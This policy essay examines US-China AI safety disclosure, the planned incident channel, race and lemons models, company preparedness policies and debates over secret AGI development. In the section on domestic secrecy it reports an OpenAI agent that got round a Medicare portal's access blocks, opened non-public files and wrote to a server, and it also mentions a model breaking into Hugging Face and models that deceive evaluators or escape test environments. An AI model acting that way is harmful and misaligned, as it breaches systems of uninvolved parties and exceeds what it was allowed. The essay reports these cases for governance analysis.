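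Chinese regulators learn more about generative AI services than the public does. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Officials can also inspect training data and algorithms. They publish a list of the services that have filed, but not the assessments. The technical standard for these filings lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A company could therefore satisfy the regulator that its chatbot avoids forbidden political content without showing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and an American official who read the complete file might not learn this either.

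China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national standards committee for cybersecurity, covers more of the dangers that worry American researchers. The risks it lists include models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and its recommendations include safety checks by developers during training. But Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance and gives no outside evaluator a legal right to examine a model in training. The framework is good evidence that Chinese experts recognise these dangers, but weak evidence that companies act on them.

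| Information | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and methods | Best models closed, few training details | Many leading models open, with detailed papers |
| Safety tests and frameworks | Most leading companies publish both | Published by some companies, usually in less detail |
| Confidential filings | Risk summaries and incident reports under state laws | Security assessments, and inspection of data and algorithms |
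| Military AI | General policies public, systems and tests secret | General positions public, systems and tests secret |

Critics have a good case when they say that China does not match American safety reports. But China discloses more development data than the United States does, so they are wrong if they say that the United States gives such data away and gets none back.

### Will Chinese openness last?

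The Chinese government currently supports open models. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called the present a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai. He also warned about the technology's advance. The Wire China suggests that limits on open weights may now be necessary.

Commercial reasons for openness may weaken as Chinese companies catch up. A follower can win users by giving away a model that few would pay for, and a company short of chips can let others run the model on theirs. A company with one of the world's best models gives up more revenue by publishing it. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but withheld the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025. Meta was once the main American publisher of open weights, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be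 careful about what it released.

Investors may add to the pressure on labs to be less open. Zhipu and MiniMax are already listed, and Zhao notes that Moonshot has reportedly moved towards listing in Hong Kong. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights. A longer delay would let it earn more before other companies could offer the same model, without formally abandoning openness.

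Security concerns could also lead Beijing to intervene. Chinese rules mainly apply to companies that provide a service to the public, and Zhao points out that publishing weights may not clearly count as one. Once others have copied the weights, the developer can do little to control or withdraw them. If the government came to fear what the best models could do, it might therefore require approval before publication.

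The most likely change is that Chinese companies hold back their strongest models and continue to publish weaker ones. They have not promised the United States anything, so they could do this without breaking an agreement. American officials can use Chinese openness while it lasts, but planning on still having it in a few years would be risky.

### When disclosure pays without a return

Bostrom's 2017 analysis of openness helps explain why it matters which country publishes know-how. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term but was less sure about the long term, partly because the answer depends on whose welfare counts. People alive today have more reason to want fast progress, while someone who gives equal weight to future generations has more reason to accept delay if it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

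Bostrom worried mainly about the end of the race. Suppose a safety method takes four months to apply. A leader that is six months ahead can use it and still finish first, but if published code and research have cut its lead to three months, it has to choose between safety and winning. Bostrom was considering what is good for the world, not for the country that discloses. But his example also shows that publishing a leader's know-how is more dangerous than publishing a follower's. When Chinese companies publish their methods, they do not shrink the American lead over China, although they may help other competitors get closer to both.

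Safety information works differently because a rival's accident could harm everyone. Suppose an American laboratory discovers how to stop a model escaping from its test environment. A Chinese laboratory with the same problem has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that would do 1,000 units of harm to each country, and the American fix would halve that chance. Publishing the fix is then worth 10 units to the United States, even if China discloses nothing in return. If publication also raises China's chance of winning the race by half a percentage point, and coming first instead of second is worth 1,000 units, the expected loss is 5 units, so the United States should publish.

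In this example, publishing the fix would not be a mistake even if China took it, kept its own discoveries secret and came out further ahead. Publishing alone is harder to justify when a document reveals more. If publication raises the rival's chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points, the publisher loses 15 from the race, so a country that publishes alone loses 5 overall. Its silent rival gains 25, of which 10 comes from its own lower risk of an accident and 15 from the race. If both countries publish equally useful findings, the effects on the race cancel out and each gains 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country should offer such findings only in exchange for something similar, or remove the parts that help the rival to compete.

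The calculation also assumes that the rival uses the fix to reduce risk. Stafford and colleagues warned that a rival might instead treat the fix as a reason to deploy something it had been holding back.

The United States has shared safety ideas with a rival before. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration publicly described the coded locks it was fitting to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. It did so partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The idea was easy to explain without revealing how to build a better bomb, whereas some AI safety research is hard to explain without revealing how to build more capable AI.

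Disclosure can also reassure a rival, and an embarrassing admission does so better than a general promise to take safety seriously. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Such an admission gives Chinese officials some reason to trust OpenAI's other reports, but it may also worry them because it shows that the company's controls failed.

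A country that discloses first may also influence the standards that others adopt. Western researchers had publicly described models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments before China's framework named these dangers, and their work probably contributed to their inclusion. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports a conversation in which Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that California could act before the federal government, build trust and a set of rules, and then extend them more widely.

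This influence has limits. Dario Amodei pairs his proposals for slowing AI development with measures to block chip sales, restrict distillation and prevent theft. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a package by its effect on competition as well as safety. China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, as a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China is unlikely to accept a standard just because American companies or states adopted it first.

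American legislators and the public can use a safety report regardless of what China publishes. If an American law reveals that a laboratory is badly run, American officials can do something about it.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also exchange disclosure for restraint, as in the pact that Stafford and Trager describe, where the leader shares some of its discoveries for as long as a laggard stays out of the race for one powerful technology. In each period of their model, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause a failure that harms both states. Each discovery brings a steady income, which the two states split once both have the discovery. One future discovery will be a breakthrough, although nobody knows which. The first state to reach it gets a permanent benefit, and the other suffers a permanent loss.

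Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a new discovery short of the breakthrough, it gives an older one to the laggard, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts its own research, the pact ends permanently and both are free to race. The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

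The size of the gap can decide whether the pact holds. In the paper's main example, the pact holds only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. The example's figures imply that in an open race the laggard would reach the breakthrough first about 35 per cent of the time from one discovery behind, 24 per cent from two and 17 per cent from three. At one discovery behind, the laggard's chance of winning is high enough that it prefers to race. At three or more, its chance is low enough that the leader prefers to stop sharing.

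A leader cannot always rely on a distant laggard to give up. In the example, catching up by one discovery is worth 0.45 to the laggard in every later period, or about 8.6 in total after discounting future income by 5 per cent a period. A period of research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, so it is worth an expected 3.4 to the laggard. It costs only 1.25, including the expected harm to the laggard from its own failures, so the laggard continues even with no hope of winning. The leader breaks the pact with such a distant laggard because it saves 8.6 by withholding one discovery and loses only about 6.4 from the race that follows.

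The result depends on the income from ordinary discoveries. If that income is low, a wide enough gap always prevents a race because the laggard drops out on its own. If it is very high, no gap will make both sides cooperate. At incomes in between, cooperation may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. Higher stakes can make this middle range of gaps possible, because the leader has more to fear from losing. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 per period to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

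If the leader pays the laggard to stay out instead of sharing knowledge, the gap grows with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it happens, so the agreement may collapse at the outset. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to retaliate. In some cases, however, payment works and sharing does not.

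The pact can survive some secrecy. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. Cheating is not worthwhile if the breakthrough is probably far off or if failures are likely or very damaging, because the laggard would bear the costs of research and could not openly use what it found. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader agrees to share one discovery at fixed intervals. If it has to share one every three periods and has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, it will find nothing new before a given deadline 22 per cent of the time. A run of bad luck could leave it with nothing to share, which the laggard could not distinguish from cheating.

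Stafford and Trager compare their pact with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that they would get nothing in return, and some could have built a bomb within years. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the final text commits members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

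Historians disagree about whether this exchange of technology for restraint was the treaty's purpose. Stafford and Trager cite Swango's argument that the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it also shared technology with non-members. Alliances gave many states another reason to do without a bomb. There is also evidence that countries that receive civilian nuclear help become more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty appears to make them less likely to start. India, which never joined, used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada for its 1974 nuclear test. Most major suppliers then required recipients to belong to a non-proliferation agreement.

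A similar bargain over AI would be harder to reach. The treaty lets countries use reactors while forbidding bombs, but no equally clear line separates ordinary AI research from work that might lead to transformative AI. The laggard would also have to accept permanent second place, which China shows no sign of doing. The leader's offer is worth less if the laggard can get the same thing through distillation or theft, and a leader that publishes its know-how freely gives up something it might have traded.

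President Trump's view of the gap also suggests that a bargain is unlikely. In September he said that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The leader in the model behaves this way when the gap is too wide. But most public estimates put the gap between three and eight months, and a leader that overestimates its lead may refuse a pact that would benefit it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and governments have aimed for something smaller.

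### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. No second round followed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

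The two governments returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). Bessent added that the United States could hold such talks because it was in the lead. Trump's confidence therefore makes it easier for him to approve talks, as Chan also observed, even though it makes him less willing to share technology.

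On 20 September, 12 days after American agencies accused Chinese companies of mass distillation, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. He proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as calling it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the AI talks left out export controls. It also quotes his recent warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race.

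Trump and Xi adopted much of the proposal at their Washington summit later that week. On 26 September both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His refusal to open up American technology did not necessarily contradict Bessent's call for transparency, since a government can report an incident without sharing the model that caused it.

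The Chinese foreign ministry disclosed little about the next round of the dialogue. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend, a spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that, in separate military talks, a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

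Bessent described the plans more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. An exchange on testing would fill part of the largest gap in Chinese disclosure, but officials can explain how they test models without revealing the results.

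Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

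The most specific result came from Bessent the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says the presidents agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This is broader than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons but less firm because, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, neither government included it in a written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor the arrangement.

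Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a notable change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and counted the September talks between Bessent and He as the first round. Officials might count the leaders' discussion of AI in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, but on 24 November, five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. By 5 December there was no clear public evidence that the officials had met on the 27th, and no published result.

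### What the incident channel leaves open

The September announcement set no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked AFP whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Those events would call for different experts and responses. The United States would also be reluctant to tell China that someone had stolen an American model, especially if it suspected China.

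International rules on nuclear accidents are an example of a more complete agreement. Governments adopted a convention on early notification within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. It covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and could significantly affect safety in another country. Governments must report details including the time, place and nature of the accident, and each member must name a point of contact. An AI incident is harder to define because it may leave no physical trace, and investigators may need weeks to learn whether a model acted by itself or followed a person's instructions.

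Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, imagines American or Chinese AI agents gaining access to sensitive infrastructure in the other country. Neither government has an established way to show that it did not order such an attack, which is one reason to have a communication channel. A quick warning could help, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. To be convincing, it would have to supply evidence such as the agent's logs, which might also reveal what the agent could do.

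Nobody has said publicly who will answer the alerts. Bessent and He are economic officials, and 聯合新聞網 reports that the two countries have prepared the dialogue through their trade consultations. Intelligence agencies or the armed forces may know more about a serious incident but be less willing to discuss it. A line also does little good if one side declines the call, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

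玉渊谭天 reports that Chinese participants wanted the November talks to settle how quickly each side must report an incident, what it must share and what would happen if it failed to report. It also says the two countries first need a common definition of a major risk. These are sensible requests, but penalties would be difficult to apply. The United States might never learn that China had failed to report an incident, and if it did, closing the channel in response would leave both countries worse informed.

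After an alert, the receiving government might want to isolate its own systems, ask for technical help or demand that the other side shut down a model. The announced terms do not specify whether it could expect an answer to either request, or whether it must keep the information secret. If a government fears that its warning will leak to newspapers or a rival company, it will put off sending it until it has no choice.

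The channel also cannot pass on information before companies report it. Even when a company meets the reporting deadlines in California or New York, its report goes to state officials, who would still have to forward it to whoever runs the channel in Washington. The Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached its data portal in June.

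## When safety effort is hidden

A government that receives a warning from a rival still has to judge how carefully that rival works, which is harder to see than the rival's capabilities. A developer can prove a capability by letting others use the model, and a weak model cannot fake a high score on a private test. Safety effort consists largely of things outsiders never see, such as the tests a company ran, the weeks it waited before release and the staff who watch what its models do internally, so a careless company can describe its efforts as convincingly as a careful one.

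A clean record is also weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident with each release, and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. An outsider who starts out thinking the two equally likely and then sees ten releases without an accident should raise the probability that the developer is careful only from 50 to 60 per cent.

Race models in which capabilities are public avoid the problem of hidden safety effort, because each state can infer its rival's caution from the gap in their capabilities. In practice, two companies with the same lead may differ greatly in how much of it they use for safety.

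### Why unseen care goes unrewarded

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden quality can ruin a market for used cars. In a version of his example, owners value their cars at anything from 0 to $10,000, with every value equally likely, and buyers would pay 50% more than the owner's value, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so all cars have the same price. If that price is $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $6,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, who will not pay $6,000. A lower price drives away more of the good cars, and the same calculation applies at every price, so nobody sells a car.

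An AI developer decides how much care to take, whereas a car's owner can do little about its condition. Suppose hospitals would pay 100 for a carefully tested model and 60 for a careless one, and testing costs the developer 20. If hospitals can see the difference, the careful developer keeps 80 and the careless one keeps 60. If they can't, and half of developers are careful, hospitals will pay about 80 for any model. The careful developer then keeps 60 and the careless one keeps 80, so careful developers have a reason to stop testing. Once they all stop, the price falls to 60, and every developer earns 60 instead of the 80 a careful one earned when hospitals could see the difference.

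Safety measures can take substantial resources. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A customer who pays for that computing power does not get a faster or more capable model.

Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can rescue a market. A guarantee works less well against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. Brand names help when customers discover poor quality soon after buying, but a developer might skip a test for years before the danger the test was meant to detect appeared.

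### Two developers who cannot check each other

Hidden safety effort also affects what rivals do. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to delay a new model for four months of safety tests. The table shows their payoffs, with A's first. If only one developer runs the tests, it loses customers and still faces the danger from its rival's model.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | −20, 5 |
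| A skips | 5, −20 | 0, 0 |

Each company would test if it knew the other would. But each thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other is reckless and would skip the tests regardless. Even if A assumes that B will test unless B is reckless, A expects 2.5 from testing (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20) and 3.75 from skipping (0.75 × 5). B reasons the same way, so both skip and get nothing, although they could have had 10 each.

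A promise from B does not help, because a reckless B would make the same promise as a careful one to get A to test, which would raise B's payoff from 0 to 5. An imperfect inspection can help. If careful developers always pass and reckless ones pass half the time, a pass raises A's confidence that B is careful from 75 to 86 per cent, above the 80 per cent at which testing becomes worthwhile. In this example, an inspection needs to catch only slightly more than one in four reckless developers, provided that both developers undergo it and trust it.

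AI companies have begun to try something similar. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols provide for a secure workspace on the premises, discussions with employees and publication of findings. Other American companies could learn a good deal about OpenAI's precautions from this. But a Chinese developer would also have to trust assessors that OpenAI had invited, and would gain no assurance about OpenAI's American competitors.

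OpenAI has also asked leading developers to adopt common thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, one aim is to spare careful companies a commercial disadvantage. The thresholds would do this only if companies could check that their competitors had met the requirements.

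### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have safety policies that explicitly depend on what rivals do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm if criminals can use another. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states more bluntly that "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

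To use the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show this. If every developer followed the same rule, none could be the first to relax its safeguards, because each would need to point to a less careful rival. The clause could still let a fall in standards spread once it had begun.

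OpenAI's safety advisory group also considers rivals when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Under the framework, it looks at the existing risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not attach the same conditions to this step, although OpenAI says it will publish its reasons for major deployment decisions. If a rival keeps good safeguards secret, the existing risk could look higher than it is, and the risk OpenAI adds could look smaller.

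OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In early September, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its new model, Astra.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

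An appendix sets out when Anthropic will hold itself to something close to the stricter standard. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. The table compares its two main commitments with OpenAI's clause.

| Commitment | What the company must know | What follows | If it does not know |
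|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, careless rival | A rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may relax its own safeguards | Its safeguards stay as they are |
| Anthropic, clear lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | It delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | It has no such duty |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | All competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument | It matches or exceeds their precautions, and delays if necessary | It has no such duty |

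A lack of evidence about competitors' precautions therefore keeps OpenAI's stricter standard in force but leaves Anthropic's inactive. A single secretive competitor can be enough to keep Anthropic's from applying. If each of four close competitors had an independent 80 per cent chance of providing strong evidence of its precautions, all four would do so only 41 per cent of the time. Anthropic concedes that "in many cases, we will not have enough information" to tell whether a commitment applies, and that it will have to use its judgement.

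These rules also give rivals a reason to mislead. A competitor could hide a nearly equal model to persuade Anthropic that it has a clear lead and should slow down, or exaggerate its own progress to remove Anthropic's duty to wait. OpenAI's clause is harder to manipulate when the safeguards concern a released model, since anyone with access can test whether it refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders cannot test how well a rival guards its model weights or monitors the models it uses internally.

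The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as an admission that Anthropic will keep pace in the race even when a release would be unsafe. Anthropic replies in later versions of the policy that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but it does not commit to pausing. GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, thinks in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would break. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

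A company can apply an unconditional promise without knowing anything about its rivals, but the promise is of little use if the company later withdraws it. Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise as a precaution, saying that the situation it feared, in which careful companies pause while careless ones continue, had not yet happened. Conditional promises may last longer, but they make evidence about other companies' safety work much more important. GovAI notes that even Anthropic's new risk reports rely largely on self-reporting.

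### Secrecy at home

A government may also know little about the most advanced models of its own country's developers. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, guessed that the public usually heard of a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. Companies use models internally during that time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and release to customers as separate stages that need different protections. A report published at release therefore comes after two of the three stages in which something could go wrong.

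Companies sometimes disclose a danger before they release a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that, after internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that category. By contrast, the public learned about another unreleased model when OpenAI disclosed that the model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

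The breach of an Australian government website shows how long an incident can stay hidden. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public medicine spending as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some of the information, the agent got round the restrictions. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The portal held no individual medical records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

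OpenAI found the breach on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach. It found the breach during a review that it began after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems had also failed to detect it.

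The other 30 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then sent its warning to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, which runs the portal, took five more days to alert the country's cyber intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also show delays in Canberra.

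A shorter reporting deadline could have shortened only the delay between OpenAI detecting the incident and reporting it. To detect it sooner, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring, and outsiders cannot easily see how good a company's monitoring is. A developer that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not, and will look less safe if it reports them honestly. Other governments should therefore be cautious about treating a lack of reports from a company or country as evidence of safety.

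Companies may also keep quiet about incidents. If admitting an incident costs a company 10 in lost business and legal trouble, and hiding it costs 50 if someone finds out, hiding is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in five. Heavier penalties for concealment, or more lenient treatment of companies that report promptly, would make hiding less attractive.

It is hard for a government to judge how far ahead its country is in an AI race. Scores for released models do not show the real lead, and the government learns about unreleased domestic models mainly from the companies that build them. A company that opposes regulation benefits if officials think China is close behind, while one seeking investors benefits from seeming far ahead. Either claim may be true, but officials who cannot inspect the models have little basis for choosing between them.

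Governments increasingly use AI from the same companies in diplomacy and security. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* observes that suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons not to disclose failures in this sensitive work. An official might therefore assess a foreign rival using a system whose weaknesses only its supplier knows.

### What players did in simulated races

Simulation games let researchers observe how people behave when they can hide their plans. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI. Three of the four researchers had helped design the game and had run the sessions, which totaled almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players.

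The players form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort among projects. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep either kind of choice secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using judgement, dice, and scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic power. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to determine whether it is safe.

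Teams used secrecy freely, and most criticised others' unethical conduct in public while using underhand tactics in private. For example, a company might sign a treaty not to advance AI until the necessary safety research was complete, then continue in secret. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. Companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often gave it low priority themselves. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

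Theft often changed who was ahead in the race. Late in a game, one side commonly led in AI research while the other led in hacking and could steal its rival's work, even when companies and governments pooled their defences. Building up hacking power also seemed more destabilising than building up armed forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. But even when all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance as fast as they could. In quite a few games, a team that was about to lose attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

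These results cannot show how likely any of this is in reality. The facilitators built some of the behaviour into the rules, which let companies race ahead unless governments acted early and made technical progress faster than the designers expected. The facilitators also used their own judgement to decide many of the outcomes they later analysed. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the review relies on memory. The players came mostly from groups already interested in AI risk, and people in Britain, the United States and Europe usually played the Chinese leaders. Because the game has a final turn, cheating is more attractive than it would be for real states, which must keep dealing with each other. The games are more useful for finding moves that planners might have overlooked, such as a last-minute theft by the side that is behind in research.

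### The argument over secret development

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about progress towards AGI was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, and thought the winner might be a developer that cut corners on safety or used its AI to seize power. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explains why he changed his mind.

Kokotajlo predicts that a company with AGI will try to hide it while using it to build still more powerful systems, because it fears a public backlash, faster competitors and government intervention. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. He thinks the most likely result is an AI that this group wrongly believes to be safe. Even if the AI were safe, the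 group could use it to take power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo no longer thinks that secrecy adds much safety, because rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway and the Chinese government will probably find out what is happening. He proposes that once a model reaches a set score on certain tests, its developer should publish its best internal results and a written case that its systems are safe, but not the model weights. Employees could criticise that case in public without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models in use inside the company. Kokotajlo guesses that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, though he says he is not confident in his argument and even less confident in the specific proposals.

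Supporters of secrecy can reply that American companies are also rivals. One American company is unlikely to spy on another as effectively as a foreign intelligence service could, so it would learn more from a public announcement. News of a breakthrough would show the company where to direct its research and help it raise money. Giving 10,000 people access would also create many chances for distillation. And a government that learned its rival was close to AGI might try to sabotage the project, as losing teams did in the games.

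If rivals are already racing as hard as they can, an announcement cannot do much to increase their spending. But a company that has committed all its money and chips can still shorten its safety tests, and news that it is slightly behind gives it a reason to do so. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore more convincing about spending than about safety.

Kokotajlo's proposals also differ in how much they would help rivals. Internal test results reveal the most about a company's lead, so companies would do better to send them to officials in confidence, as with California's summaries of internal risks. A published safety case and open criticism from employees would reveal much more about whether the company is careful, without necessarily revealing how it trained its models. Giving outside researchers access falls in between. A few hundred vetted people could examine an unreleased model far more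 thoroughly than a small internal team, with fewer opportunities for copying than with his 10,000.

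## Why proof of compliance can threaten security

A company risks losing secrets to its competitors when it admits outside researchers. A state that admits a rival's inspectors may also make itself easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this danger is the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons.

The usual explanation for the lack of such agreements is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can make cheating visible by giving inspectors enough access. If monitoring were perfect, a state that cheated would gain nothing from having signed, since its rival would notice at once and respond as it would have without an agreement. Until one side cheated, both would save the cost of arming. So if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it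 was to cheat.

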